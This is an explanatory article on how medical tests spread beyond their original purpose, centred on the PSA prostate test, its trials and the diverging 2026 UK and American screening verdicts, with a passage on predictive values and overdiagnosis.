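# Mission creep in diagnostic and screening tools: how medical tests come to be used beyond their original purpose

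## What a test is approved for, and four ways its use widens

Mission creep in medical testing is the spread of a test beyond the use for which its developers designed and evaluated it. A test usually starts with a narrow use, limited to certain patients, a certain condition and a decision that depends on the result. Later, doctors, health authorities, companies or patients apply it to other people, conditions or decisions, often before anyone has checked that it helps there. The best-known case is the PSA blood test, which doctors first used to follow men already under treatment for prostate cancer and then to look for cancer in men who felt well. The uses of fetal heart monitors, newborn blood tests, prenatal and embryo tests, Covid rapid tests and medical AI software have also widened. Evaluations of AI models now raise the same question of whether a test suits its new use, because developers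 built them to measure progress or warn of danger and now use them in deciding whether to release a model.

A test that works in one group may well work in another, so wider use is not necessarily a mistake. But evidence for the original use is rarely enough to show that the test works in a new one, so the new use has to be studied too.

### The measurement and the test

A laboratory can measure the same substance in the same way for many purposes. Wright and Zimmern (2014), in *Conceptual issues for screening in the genomic era*, therefore distinguish the assay, which is the scientific measurement, from the test, which is that measurement applied and interpreted in a particular context. Evaluating an assay requires checking only its technical accuracy, such as whether a sequencer reads a gene correctly. Evaluating a test also requires considering the disease, the population and the purpose.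 Even when the sequencer reads the gene equally well, a genetic variant may cause one disease but be only weakly associated with another, or may predict illness very well in a family where many members are already ill but poorly in someone from the general population.

A test's indication specifies the people, condition and purpose it is meant for. Definitions emphasise different parts of this. EUPATI's *Indication*, a glossary entry from a European patient-education programme, defines the term by the health condition that a drug, device or procedure should cure, relieve, prevent or diagnose, while *Appraising clinical applicability of studies* defines it as an intervention in a specific population. The intended use is the official version of the indication, which the manufacturer states and for which a regulator authorises the product. Any other use is off-label. In most countries, doctors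 may lawfully order a test off-label on their own judgement, but the manufacturer may not advertise it for that purpose. An off-label use may be unproven, but some rest on good evidence that no company ever submitted to a regulator.

The most important distinction among a test's purposes is between diagnosis and screening. A diagnostic test looks for the cause of a patient's complaint. A screening test looks for disease, or the risk of it, in people who have no symptoms. Wright and Zimmern compared nine definitions of screening, from one that a US commission wrote in 1951 to that of the UK National Screening Committee, and the absence of symptoms was the only element common to all nine. They give equal weight to an element that some of the definitions lack, which is that somebody offers the test to a person who did not ask for it. This can happen in an organised programme, or when a doctor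 seeing a patient about a bad knee also checks for something unrelated. In both cases, Wright and Zimmern hold screening to a higher standard than diagnosis, because a positive result is less likely to be right in someone without symptoms, and because whoever proposes a test that the person did not ask for takes on more of the responsibility for its harms.

### Four directions

A test's use can widen in four ways. The same assay can be used for a different disease, in a different population, for a different purpose, or with a different cut-off for an abnormal result.

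The most obvious way a test's use widens is that doctors begin to offer a test meant for patients with symptoms to people without any, or to people younger, older or healthier than those in the original studies. Its use can also extend to new conditions when a laboratory looks for something else in a sample it already holds, which usually costs little. A test can also be used for a new decision, even if the people and the condition stay the same. An infected person stays at home because of a positive Covid test, whereas an employer who admits staff on a negative result is relying on a different property of the same test. Finally, if the threshold for an abnormal result is lowered, some results that used to be considered normal are counted as findings.

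*Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* distinguishes vertical creep, in which a psychiatric concept expands to include milder cases, from horizontal creep, in which it expands to include new kinds of condition. Vertical creep corresponds to lowering a test's threshold, and horizontal creep to using the test for a new condition. The scheme does not cover using a test on new people or for new decisions, because neither changes the definition of the disease.

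Blood pressure illustrates the effect of a threshold well, because the cuff and the units never change. In 2003 and 2007 European medical societies issued guidelines on preventing heart disease and on managing hypertension. Norwegian researchers then estimated the effect of each in Norway, using HUNT 2, a survey of about 65,000 adults in one county in 1995–97. *Sustainable and responsible preventive medicine*, a doctoral thesis (Getz, 2006), includes the calculation for the 2003 guidelines, which would label three in four adults as needing counselling and follow-up for high cholesterol, high blood pressure or both. Cholesterol accounted for much of this. Among women aged 40 to 44, about 20% were over the blood-pressure limit or already on drugs for it, and 69% were over the cholesterol limit. InSight+, an Australian medical news site, has since reported a stronger claim, that more than three-quarters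 of Norwegian adults had become eligible for drug treatment of hypertension, which is not what Getz and her colleagues counted.

The 2007 guidelines, which dealt specifically with hypertension, gave a similar result. Petursson, Getz and colleagues (2009), in *Current European guidelines for management of arterial hypertension*, calculated that 74% of adults would need regular clinical attention, drugs or both. The guidelines covered everyone from 120/80 mmHg upwards and sorted them by blood pressure and other risk factors. Follow-up alone would have occupied 99 general practitioners per 100,000 adults, but the county had only 87 per 100,000 for all general practice. The 74% figure may be somewhat too high, because the survey data were ten years old and blood pressure in the county was fairly high. The workload estimate, however, leaves out the visits needed to make the diagnosis.

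The threshold moved again in 2024, when the European Society of Cardiology advised drugs for people of any age with pressures of 130–139/80–89 if three months of other measures had not helped and their estimated ten-year risk of a cardiovascular event exceeded 10%. Almost every European over 70 exceeds that risk on the society's recommended calculator. Kjeldsen, Gjelsvik and Klemsdal (2026), in *Treatment of hypertension in Norway in relation to new European hypertension guidelines*, conclude that nearly all Norwegians over 70 would become candidates for drugs, although the guidelines make exceptions for the frail. They openly oppose the change, but a trial supports their view. In HOPE-3, which randomised 12,705 people, blood-pressure drugs helped only the third of participants who started with the highest pressure, above 143.5.

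The definitions of other conditions have also widened. *Too Much, Too Mild, Too Early* (Hofmann, 2022) cites a change in the definition of osteoporosis that raised its prevalence among American women over 65 from 21% to 72%. *Caution diagnosis creep* describes a 2013 review of 16 expert-panel publications on 14 common conditions. Ten of the publications proposed a wider definition, one proposed a narrower one, and five proposed changes whose effect was unclear.

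### The same test in a different crowd

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test correctly flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. To judge whether their own result is right, patients need the predictive values instead. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, and the negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct. Both depend on prevalence, which is how common the condition is among the people taking the test.

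A test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity could be given to 10,000 people in a specialist clinic, where 20% have the condition, and to 10,000 people in the general population, where 0.5% do.

| | 20% prevalence | 0.5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 2,000 | 50 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,800 | 45 |
| Missed | 200 | 5 |
| People without the condition | 8,000 | 9,950 |
| Wrongly flagged | 400 | about 498 |
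| Correctly cleared | 7,600 | about 9,452 |
| Positive predictive value | 82% | 8% |
| Negative predictive value | 97.4% | 99.95% |

In the clinic, 1,800 of 2,200 positives are correct. In the general population it is 45 of about 543, or one in twelve. The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

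When a condition is rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, because even a small error rate applies to nearly everybody. The calculation is quicker with odds. This test flags people with the condition 18 times as often as people without it (90% against 5%), so a positive result multiplies the odds of having the condition by 18. Odds of 1 to 4 become 4.5 to 1, and odds of 1 to 199 become roughly 1 to 11.

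The negative predictive value of 99.95% in the bottom row of the table is less impressive than it looks, because 99.5% of the general population does not have the condition anyway. In the clinic, about one in 39 people who test negative does have it. Positive results are least reliable in the general population, and negative results in the clinic.

### When sensitivity itself changes

The calculation above assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the test is used on new people, but they often change. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain why. Doctors diagnose many diseases by drawing a line across a continuous range of some quantity, such as blood glucose. Every measurement contains some error, which hardly matters for people far from the line but can easily push those close to it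 onto the wrong side. A hospital sees many patients with advanced disease, far above the line, and the test catches them. In the community, more of the people who have the disease have it mildly, so the test misses a larger share. This variation in accuracy between groups is called the spectrum effect. The researchers suggest that a pregnancy test would show it too, looking more accurate in an antenatal clinic, where most women are either well into pregnancy or clearly not pregnant, than in a population that includes women a few days pregnant.

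In an invented case, a family doctor considers a new test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds. One study compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from an orthopaedic clinic, and found sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. In a sample with that mix, about 96% of positive results would be correct. Only about 10% of the doctor's own patients have a bacterial infection, so he adjusts the figure to 78%. A second study, in a general population where prevalence was also 10%, found sensitivity of 72% and specificity of 92%. With those figures, only half of positive results would be correct. The textbook correction for prevalence therefore still left the doctor's estimate too high, and he would have given antibiotics to many people who did not need them.

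The size of the effect varies a good deal in practice. Usher-Smith and her co-authors cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which sensitivity or specificity shifted with prevalence in about one in three. They also cite an exercise test for coronary artery disease in which a positive result multiplied the odds of disease by 17 in patients with lower blood pressure but by only 3.8 in those with higher blood pressure. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* offers evidence from the microscopic diagnosis of *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium. *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* warns that the sensitivity of tuberculosis tests might fall substantially in community screening, because researchers tend to recruit people who came to a clinic with symptoms, who carry more of the bacteria that the tests detect.

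The effect can favor wider use. When a test moves from a high-risk group to a low-risk one, its sensitivity typically falls but its specificity rises, which spares some healthy people a false alarm. Nobody can tell in advance how the two changes will balance, so Usher-Smith and colleagues want developers to evaluate a test in the population that will take it.

### Correct results that do no good

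Unlike the harms described so far, overdiagnosis is harm from correct results. Moynihan, Doust and Henry (2012), in *Preventing overdiagnosis*, define it narrowly as diagnosing a person without symptoms with a disease that would never have caused symptoms or early death. They also give a broad definition, which includes shifting thresholds, overtreatment and the marketing of disease. Carter, Rogers and colleagues, in *The challenge of overdiagnosis begins with its definition*, object that people now use the word to mean different things, and they ask for precise, case-by-case definitions in research and clinical work. The narrow definition is more useful for judging a test because it separates overdiagnosis from false positives.

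The 498 people with false positives in the 0.5% column do not have the condition, and a better follow-up test can show this. But some of the 45 people with correct positives, say 15, may have a form of the disease so slow that they would otherwise have died of something else without ever noticing it. A follow-up test will confirm their diagnosis. They may go on to surgery or years of drugs, and they will probably believe that the test saved them. They are successes in the accuracy figures, and a perfect test would find all of them. Doctors cannot tell which patients have been overdiagnosed in this way, so researchers infer overdiagnosis from whole populations, typically when diagnoses rise without a matching fall in deaths. Hofmann gives the example of ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to a milk duct of the breast, some cases of which never develop into disease.

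Screening is especially prone to this because it looks for disease that has not yet caused symptoms. Wilson and Jungner's *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, published by the World Health Organization in 1968, set out the classic checklist of ten principles for deciding when to screen. The disease should be an important health problem with a recognisable latent or early stage, and doctors should understand how it develops from that stage onwards. The test should be suitable, and acceptable to the population. There should be an accepted treatment, facilities for diagnosis and treatment, and an agreed policy on whom to treat as a patient. The programme's cost, including diagnosis and treatment, should be in proportion to overall medical spending, and the search for cases should continue over time instead of happening once.

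Only one of the ten principles, the suitable test, is about accuracy. A manufacturer can show excellent sensitivity and specificity without addressing the other nine. The principle about understanding how the disease develops bears on overdiagnosis, and doctors have little evidence of how a condition develops if they have only seen it in people with symptoms.

### Where the term "indication creep" comes from

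The phrase "indication creep" was in print by 2007, as a warning about off-label prescribing. Djulbegovic and Paul (2011) used it alongside "prevention creep" in the subtitle of *From Efficacy to Effectiveness in the Face of Uncertainty*. They observe that most clinical research tests whether an intervention can work under ideal study conditions. Far less of it examines whether the intervention works in ordinary practice or is worth the money, and there are too many clinical questions for researchers ever to answer them all. Doctors therefore extrapolate, applying the average result of a trial to a patient who may be older than the participants or have other illnesses.

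Riggs and Ubel (2015), in *The role of professional societies in limiting indication creep*, define indication creep as the spread of interventions from the specific patients in whom they have proved beneficial to broader, untested populations who may be less likely to benefit. Their example is a treatment, therapeutic hypothermia, in which doctors cool a patient after a cardiac arrest to protect the brain. Ubel (2014), in *Who should be receiving therapeutic hypothermia?*, describes two randomised trials from 2002. In one, 55% of cooled patients left hospital with good brain function, against 39% of the others; in the other trial, the figures were 49% and 26%. All the patients had one of two heart rhythms that respond well to an electric shock. Professional bodies nonetheless recommended cooling for cardiac arrest in general, including arrests with pulseless electrical activity, where the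 heart's electrical signal looks fairly normal but the heart does not beat. Fewer than 3% of those patients survived to leave hospital. Ubel estimates that if cooling gave them the same relative benefit, survival would rise to a little under 5%.

That was guesswork, as he says himself, and it stayed guesswork partly because of the creep. Once doctors regarded cooling as standard care, many thought it unethical to run a trial in which half the patients would go without it. HYPERION, a French trial of 2019, eventually randomised patients whose heart rhythms do not respond to a shock. About 10% of those cooled to 33°C recovered with good brain function, against about 6% of those kept at normal temperature. So the extrapolation of 2002 may have been partly right, but nobody could know that for seventeen years. The original evidence had meanwhile begun to look less simple, because a 2013 trial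 summarised by NEJM Journal Watch found similar outcomes whether doctors cooled patients to 33°C or only to 36°C.

Hofmann lists two related terms, "diagnostic creep" and "diagnostic expansion", among the names for the growth in diagnoses. *Values and DSM-5*, an article on a proposed psychiatric diagnosis, quotes a definition of diagnostic creep as a gradual shift in the threshold for a diagnosis under the influence of clinical practice, lobbying and other social forces. Indication creep fits tests better because it describes what happens to an intervention rather than a disease category, and a test can spread to millions of new people while the textbook definition of the disease stays the same. The term still fits tests imperfectly, because they raise problems that treatments don't. When a treatment spreads to people at lower risk, its benefit shrinks and its side effects stay about the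 same. When a test spreads this way, its results also become less reliable, and any benefit depends on what someone decides to do next.

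## The PSA blood test: from monitoring prostate cancer to screening for it

The prostate gland makes a protein called prostate-specific antigen (PSA), small amounts of which leak into the blood. In 1986 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a PSA test made by the company Hybritech for monitoring prostate cancer in men already diagnosed with it. Within a few years American doctors were using the same test to look for cancer in large numbers of healthy men, although the FDA did not approve it as an aid to detection until 1994. The two large trials that could show whether screening saved lives did not begin until 1993.

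### Eight years off-label

Removing a cancerous prostate also removes nearly all the cells that make PSA, so the level in the blood should fall almost to zero within weeks. If it rises later, the most likely source is cancer that the operation left behind. The doctor can also compare each reading with the man's earlier ones, so even a small rise is noticeable.

The test has neither advantage in a healthy man. He still has his prostate, and both normal and cancerous prostate cells produce PSA. The UK National Screening Committee's *Screening for prostate cancer* (2026), the paper behind the committee's latest advice to the British governments, lists benign enlargement, inflammation, infection, recent ejaculation and medical procedures among the things that can raise PSA levels. A man having his first test also has no earlier reading, so the doctor has to compare his result with a number derived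 from other men.

The study that did most to promote screening was *Measurement of Prostate-Specific Antigen in Serum as a Screening Test for Prostate Cancer*, published by Catalona, Smith and colleagues in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1991. The researchers tested 1,653 healthy men aged 50 or over, and about 8% had a PSA level of 4.0 nanograms per millilitre (ng/mL) or higher. Of these, 112 had a biopsy, in which a doctor samples the prostate with a needle, and 37 had cancer. The usual check at the time was a rectal examination, in which a doctor feels the gland for lumps. Alone, it would have missed 12 of the 37 cancers.

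This was good evidence that PSA testing finds cancers that a rectal exam misses. But the healthy men with PSA levels below 4.0 had no biopsy, so the researchers could not tell how many cancers the blood test missed. They also did not follow anyone for long enough to see whether earlier treatment prolonged life. Many doctors started screening anyway. In 1992 the American Cancer Society advised men to have a PSA test every year from the age of 50. The recorded incidence of prostate cancer in the United States roughly doubled between 1986 and 1992.

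The FDA's approval in 1994 followed a larger study of 6,630 men, again led by Catalona. PSA detected 82% of the cancers found in the study, and rectal examination detected 55%. The FDA approved the test as an aid to detecting cancer in men aged 50 and over, for use together with a rectal examination. This brought the official indication into line with existing practice after eight years, based only on evidence about detection.

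In *Prostate Cancer Diagnosis and Treatment After the Introduction of Prostate-Specific Antigen Screening*, Welch and Albertsen (2009) used the American incidence of 1986 as a baseline. They estimated that about 1.3 million additional men had been diagnosed by 2005, and that about a million of them had surgery or radiotherapy. They argued that most of the 1.3 million must have been overdiagnosed, because if screening had only found cancers earlier, fewer would have been found in later years, and enough time had passed for that drop to appear. The estimate assumes that incidence would otherwise have stayed level.

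### Where the cut-off of 4.0 came from

Hybritech measured PSA in 472 men with no history of prostate cancer and set the upper limit of normal at 4.0 ng/mL, a level nearly all of them fell below. Laboratories set the normal range for many substances this way. A doctor can use such a range to see whether a reading is unusual, but cannot tell from it whether the man has cancer or would benefit from treatment.

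Some of the 472 men with no history of prostate cancer may well have had an undetected one. The UK National Screening Committee estimates, from autopsy research, that about 29% of men in their sixties and almost 50% of men over 80 have an undetected prostate cancer.

The best evidence on cancer in men below the cut-off comes from a drug trial that called for a biopsy at the end regardless of PSA. *Prevalence of Prostate Cancer among Men with a Prostate-Specific Antigen Level ≤4.0 ng per Milliliter* (Thompson, Pauler and colleagues, 2004) reports on 2,950 participants whose PSA had never gone above 4.0 and whose rectal examination was normal. About 15% had cancer. The share rose steadily, with no sudden jump, from 7% of men with the lowest readings to 27% of those between 3.1 and 4.0. Most of these cancers were low grade, meaning that the cells did not look aggressive under the microscope.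 A lower cut-off would therefore detect additional dangerous cancers, along with many more harmless ones.

Doctors have still lowered the PSA cut-off. Most centres in the European screening trial used 3.0 ng/ml, and the American Cancer Society now uses the same figure for men up to 69. According to the British committee, PSA testing detects roughly 75 to 90% of men with prostate cancer, depending on age and cut-off, and 67 to 91% of men with a raised result do not have the disease.

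That last range is easy to misread. Cancer Research UK's *UK NSC recommends targeted prostate cancer screening* (2026) gave a similar figure, 8 in 10, and a reader complained that it made false alarms sound far more common than they are. The charity agreed that the figure applied only to men with a raised result and promised to make the wording clearer. In the 1991 study, for example, the 75 men whose biopsy found no cancer were 67% of those who had a biopsy but under 5% of those who took the blood test.

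### The European trial

The European Randomized Study of Screening for Prostate Cancer (ERSPC) began in 1993 and eventually included eight countries. Its main analysis covers 162,236 men who were 55 to 69 when they joined. Researchers randomly assigned them either to a group that was repeatedly offered a PSA test, in most places every four years, or to a control group that was not invited for screening.

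*European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (Roobol, de Vos and colleagues, October 2025) reports the final results after a median follow-up of 23 years. Deaths from prostate cancer were 13% lower in the screening group (95% confidence interval 5 to 20%), or 22 fewer deaths for every 10,000 men invited. The rate of prostate cancer diagnosis was 30% higher in that group.

The trial prevented one death for every 456 men invited to screening and for every 12 extra men diagnosed, compared with an equal number of control men. These extra cancers would not have been found in those 23 years without the invitation. Some of the men will have benefited from the diagnosis, for instance by avoiding painful late disease, but many had treatment and its side effects without any benefit.

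At 16 years the figures had been 628 and 18. They improved because the disease progresses slowly. Many of the deaths that screening prevents would have happened fifteen or twenty years later, so the benefit keeps accumulating. Meanwhile, symptoms and ordinary testing reveal some of the hidden cancers in the control group, and the surplus of diagnoses shrinks. The relative reduction fell from 20% at 16 years to 13%, probably because the screening rounds had long since ended and more of the recent deaths came from cancers that arose afterwards. The relative reduction and the number invited therefore give opposite impressions of whether the case for screening grew stronger between the two reports.

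Both numbers measure the effect of being invited to screening. Some invited men were never tested, and some men in the control group got tested on their own, so the benefit to a man who attends regularly is probably larger than 13%. The benefit also depends on how often he is tested. CAP, a British trial of more than 400,000 men, offered only one PSA test, and about a third of the invited men took it. Martin, Turner and colleagues (2024) reported in *Prostate-Specific Antigen Screening and 15-Year Prostate Cancer Mortality* that the death rate from prostate cancer after 15 years was 0.09 percentage points lower in the invited group than in the control group.

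### The American trial and its missing control group

The US National Cancer Institute started a trial in the same year. PLCO, named after the prostate, lung, colorectal and ovarian cancers it covered, randomised about 76,700 men aged 55 to 74. The screening group had a PSA test every year for six years, and the control group had usual medical care. In *Mortality Results from a Randomized Prostate-Cancer Screening Trial*, Andriole, Crawford and colleagues (2009) found no reduction in deaths from prostate cancer. At 13 years, 158 men in the screening group and 145 in the control group had died of the disease.

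This appears to contradict ERSPC, but many men in the control group were also having PSA tests. By 1993, usual medical care for an American man in his sixties often included one, and about 44% of the participants had been tested before they joined. The investigators estimated that 40% of the control group had a test in the first year of the trial and 52% in the sixth. These figures counted only tests within the previous year, so they understated how many men had ever been tested. Shoag, Mittal and Hu (2016) re-examined the questionnaires in *Reevaluating PSA Testing Rates in the PLCO Trial* and found that close to 90% of control men had had at least one PSA test before or during the trial.

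Researchers call this contamination of the control group, and a rough calculation shows how much it can distort a trial's result. If testing lowers a man's risk of dying of prostate cancer by 25%, and 85% of the screening group attends, as in PLCO, prostate cancer deaths in that group fall to about 79% of what they would be without testing.

- If nobody in the control group has the test, the trial shows a reduction of 21%.
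- If half of the control group has it, deaths there fall too, to 87.5% of the untested level, and the trial shows a reduction of 10%.
- If 80% of the control group has it, the trial shows a reduction of less than 2%.

The test is equally good in all three cases. The calculation is crude, since a single test in ten years is less useful than one every year, but it shows the problem. PLCO's confidence interval at 13 years ran from a 13% reduction in deaths to a 36% increase, so the trial could not distinguish a 10% benefit from no benefit. Testing before the trial also weakened the comparison, because it had already removed some of the detectable cancers. In effect, PLCO compared organised yearly screening with the haphazard screening American men were already getting. Its results give some reason to think that organised screening adds little to haphazard screening, but very little information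 about whether screening is better than none.

In *Reconciling the Effects of Screening on Prostate Cancer Mortality in the ERSPC and PLCO Trials*, Tsodikov, Gulati and colleagues (2017) used a statistical model to compare the two trials. They estimated how much earlier cancers were diagnosed in each group than they would have been without any screening, and related that difference to deaths. They found that screening lowered prostate cancer deaths by roughly 25 to 32% in both trials, compared with no screening at all. If that is right, the trials' results are consistent with each other. However, the estimate relies on modelling assumptions in place of observations from an untested control group.

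Early adoption of cooling after cardiac arrest made doctors reluctant to run a trial. The PSA trial went ahead, at great expense, but early adoption undermined it because many men in the control group were also taking the test. American researchers could probably have had a clear answer if they had started in 1987, before large numbers of healthy men were being tested.

### American advice goes back and forth

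With one trial showing a small benefit and the other none, the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an expert panel that grades preventive care, recommended against PSA screening for men of all ages in 2012. It had already advised against it for men 75 and over in 2008. *Prostate Cancer Statistics* (2026), an article on Catalona's own website, reports that prostate cancer incidence in the United States fell by almost 40% between 2007 and 2014 because doctors were diagnosing fewer cancers that had not yet spread. The American Cancer Society's statistics show incidence rising again after 2014, by about 3% a year, with the fastest rise in advanced disease. Supporters of screening blame the 2012 advice for this. The timing fits, although trends of this kind cannot rule out other causes.

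The Task Force then partly reversed its position. Mathur (2017), in *Prostate Cancer Screening Recommendations*, summarised a draft under which men aged 55 to 69 would decide individually with their doctors, while screening would still be advised against from age 70. The final 2018 version kept this advice and gave the recommendation for the younger group a grade C. Lin (2023), in *Task Force to Revisit Prostate Cancer Screening Recommendations*, thought the partial reversal was based on limited new data.

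The next revision is late. USPSTF's *Prostate Cancer* (2023) lists an update in progress and a final research plan, but no draft recommendation had appeared by August 2026. The Task Force met on 19 and 20 November 2026, for the first time since March 2025, after a period of cancelled meetings and dismissals. AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) reports that the three draft recommendations on the agenda concerned cervical cancer, alcohol and perinatal depression. The Task Force's grade affects what patients pay, because most American insurers must cover in full any service it grades A or B.

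### Two verdicts in 2026

While the Task Force was stalled, two other bodies reached opposite conclusions about screening men at average risk. Both had the European trial's results, and each commissioned a computer model to predict the effects of screening.

The British committee made its decision in March, and it became public in May. The committee advised PSA tests every two years for men aged 45 to 61 who have a harmful variant of the gene BRCA2 and a family history of breast, ovarian, pancreatic or prostate cancer. These men tend to get more aggressive cancers at a younger age, so the cancers that screening finds in them are more likely to be worth treating. The draft advice had also included men with BRCA1 variants, but the committee dropped them when newer research did not consistently show the same danger. The British government accepted the advice for England in June, and screening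 is expected to start in 2027.

In November the American Cancer Society (2026) recommended a PSA test every two years for men of average risk from 50 to 69, once a clinician has made sure they understand the benefits, limitations and harms. In its 2010 guideline, the society had advised most men to decide with a doctor whether to be tested. Some details in the table below come from EconoTimes' *American Cancer Society Sets PSA Screening Schedule for U.S. Men* (2026).

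| | UK National Screening Committee | American Cancer Society |
|---|---|---|
| Men at average risk | No screening | Every two years, 50 to 69 |
| Black men | No screening without a BRCA2 variant, for lack of data | Every year, 45 to 69 |
| Family history, no BRCA2 variant | No screening | From 45 to 69, every year or every two years depending on the history |
| Men over 70 | Very little evidence of benefit | Individual decision at 70 to 74; no routine screening from 75 |
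| Cost | Must be reasonable for the health service | Left out of the grading |
| MRI | Before any biopsy | An MRI scan, another biomarker or both, if a repeat PSA is still high |
| Active surveillance | Reduces overtreatment, but has harms of its own | First offer for low-risk cancer |

The sharpest disagreement is over harm. The British committee's model, built by researchers in Sheffield, predicted that half of the cancers found by screening at age 60 would be overdiagnosed. The first version of the model gave a figure of about 44% for yearly tests in Black men aged 55 to 60. The committee judged that a small reduction in deaths did not justify the likely incontinence and erectile dysfunction. According to the committee, the Sheffield model gives higher rates of overdiagnosis at older ages than other models do, though its average rate is lower than that of a well-known model from Rotterdam.

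The American Cancer Society accepts that screening finds harmless cancers, but argues that a diagnosis no longer has to lead to an operation. Under active surveillance, doctors follow a low-risk cancer with regular PSA tests, scans and biopsies, and treat it only if it shows signs of progressing. ProtecT, a British trial in men whose cancers were found by PSA testing, partly supports this. Lin notes that after 15 years, immediate surgery or radiotherapy had prevented no more deaths than monitoring.

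That result helps the society less than it first appears to. If most men with a cancer found by PSA do equally well without immediate treatment, they can safely wait, but it is harder to see what they gained from an early diagnosis. Many are also treated later. In ProtecT, about 61% of the monitored men had surgery or radiotherapy within 15 years. Cancer Research UK at first used a figure of this size to illustrate overtreatment, then conceded to another reader that men whose cancer had progressed would not automatically count as overtreated. Other men switched because they were anxious or preferred to have the cancer removed. ProtecT recruited its patients before MRI became routine, so the share who switch today may be lower.

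The two bodies differ less over MRI than the public debate suggests. The British committee's model sent men with a raised PSA for an MRI scan first, although many people who wrote to the committee believed it had modelled the old pathway, straight from a raised PSA to a biopsy. A later version assumed that scans were cheaper and more accurate and that more men had them, but it still did not support screening everyone. MRI spares many men a biopsy, and in a Swedish trial, GÖTEBORG-2, taking biopsies only from areas that looked suspicious on the scan roughly halved the number of insignificant cancers found. Some overdiagnosis remains, because some cancers that show up clearly on a scan would never have harmed the man.

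A gap in the evidence also affects both verdicts, especially the American one. The proof that screening prevents deaths comes from ERSPC, where for most of the trial a raised PSA led directly to a biopsy. The proof that harms have fallen comes from newer studies of MRI and surveillance, which have not run long enough to measure the effect on deaths. The society's recommendation assumes that screening can combine the benefit found in ERSPC with the reduced harms found in the newer studies. This may be right, since the scans seem to miss few dangerous cancers, but no trial has yet shown both results in the same men. The assumption is a modest extrapolation, of a kind that has been made about PSA since 1986.

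The British committee and the American Cancer Society also treat cost differently. The National Health Service would pay for a British programme, so the committee asks whether screening does more good than harm at a reasonable price, which it set at £20,000 for each additional year of life in full health. General screening did not meet that standard, even though the model left out the cost of setting up a programme. Screening did not save money in any scenario, and better treatment of late-stage cancer would make it worse value, because there would be less to gain from catching the disease early. The American Cancer Society kept financial costs out of its formal grading, although patients may still face bills for the scans and biopsies that follow a raised result.

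The two bodies also respond differently to missing evidence. Black men are more likely than others to get prostate cancer and to die of it, but too few have taken part in trials to show whether screening helps them. The British committee therefore declined to recommend screening them. The American Cancer Society advised yearly tests from 45, although its consensus statement rates the certainty about that starting age as low. Waiting for better evidence may lead to more deaths in this higher-risk group, while screening now may lead to many unnecessary operations. The society's position seems easier to defend here than for men in general, because the possible benefit is larger, but adopting it makes the missing evidence harder to collect.

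Neither verdict has ended the argument. Otis Brawley, a former chief medical officer of the American Cancer Society, and Ian Schonman criticised the new guideline in *ACS strengthens recommendation for prostate cancer screening* (The Cancer Letter, 2026). They warned in the subtitle that many people "will hear the endorsement and ignore the limitations", and the test's history gives some support to that warning. A week later, Ruth Etzioni, who had helped to reconcile the two trials, and two other co-authors of the guideline replied in *Co-authors explain why ACS strengthened prostate cancer screening guidelines* (The Cancer Letter, 2026). They wrote that screening for a cancer that kills 3% of men, and 5% of Black men, had once "seemed like a slam dunk", and that new evidence and technology now make it possible to limit the harm and keep the benefit.

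In Britain most of the pressure was in favour of screening. Of the 974 responses to the committee's draft, 834 disagreed with it and 41 agreed. Many responses came from men who believed that a PSA test had saved their lives. Some of them must be right, but overdiagnosed men believe the same thing, so overdiagnosis itself adds to demand for the test.

### TRANSFORM

The British committee is waiting for TRANSFORM, a randomised trial that began in November 2025 and is due to recruit hundreds of thousands of men. It will first compare several combinations of PSA tests, fast MRI scans and scores based on many inherited genetic variants, to see which finds the most life-threatening cancers and the fewest harmless ones. It will then test whether screening with the best combination does more good than harm. At least one in ten invitations will go to Black men.

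Meanwhile, the government is paying to keep the Sheffield model in use for another three years so that the committee can add new results as they appear. *The UK NSC's prostate cancer screening model will remain open* (UK National Screening Committee, 2026) lists Stockholm3, a Swedish test that combines several markers, among the evidence the committee is now considering. The committee had left it out of the earlier analysis because the company behind it would not allow the results to be published.

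TRANSFORM's researchers expect to share data within three years, but the committee notes that screening trials take more than ten years to show a reduction in deaths. Meanwhile, British men can still ask their doctors for a PSA test. If enough men in the control group do so, the trial will capture only part of the difference between screening and no screening, as happened in PLCO.

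## Fetal heart monitoring and thyroid ultrasound: an expansion that lasted and one that was reversed

Doctors extended PSA testing to healthy men before any trial had shown a benefit, and the argument over it continues. Two other tests spread in much the same way, but one expansion lasted and the other was reversed. Obstetricians developed continuous electronic monitoring of the baby's heartbeat for risky labours, then adopted it for almost all labours. American hospitals have kept it despite disappointing trials. In South Korea, clinics began offering healthy people cheap ultrasound scans of the thyroid, a hormone-producing gland in the neck. The country's thyroid cancer diagnoses rose about fifteenfold in under two decades, then fell by almost half in three years.

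### What the heart trace shows

Contractions of the womb briefly reduce the baby's oxygen supply. Most babies cope easily, but a severe and prolonged shortage can kill the baby or damage its brain. Lack of oxygen also changes the baby's heart rate, so doctors hope to spot a shortage early enough to deliver the baby by caesarean or with forceps.

The monitor, a cardiotocograph, records the baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions on one timeline, using sensors strapped to the mother's abdomen or an electrode on the baby's scalp. Staff check the baseline heart rate, normally 110 to 160 beats a minute, how much it fluctuates, and any temporary rises and falls. Warning signs include a slowing that comes well after a contraction begins, called a late deceleration, and a loss of the normal small fluctuations. The older method is intermittent auscultation, in which a midwife or nurse listens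 with a fetal stethoscope or a hand-held ultrasound device. Alfirevic, Gyte and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)*, note that guidelines recommend listening at least every 15 minutes in the first stage of labour and every five minutes in the second. Those intervals were based on common sense, because nobody had compared different ones.

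A normal fetal heart trace is good evidence that the baby has enough oxygen, but *Intermittent Auscultation for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Surveillance* states that most abnormal patterns do not reliably indicate a lack of oxygen.

### From risky labours to nearly all labours

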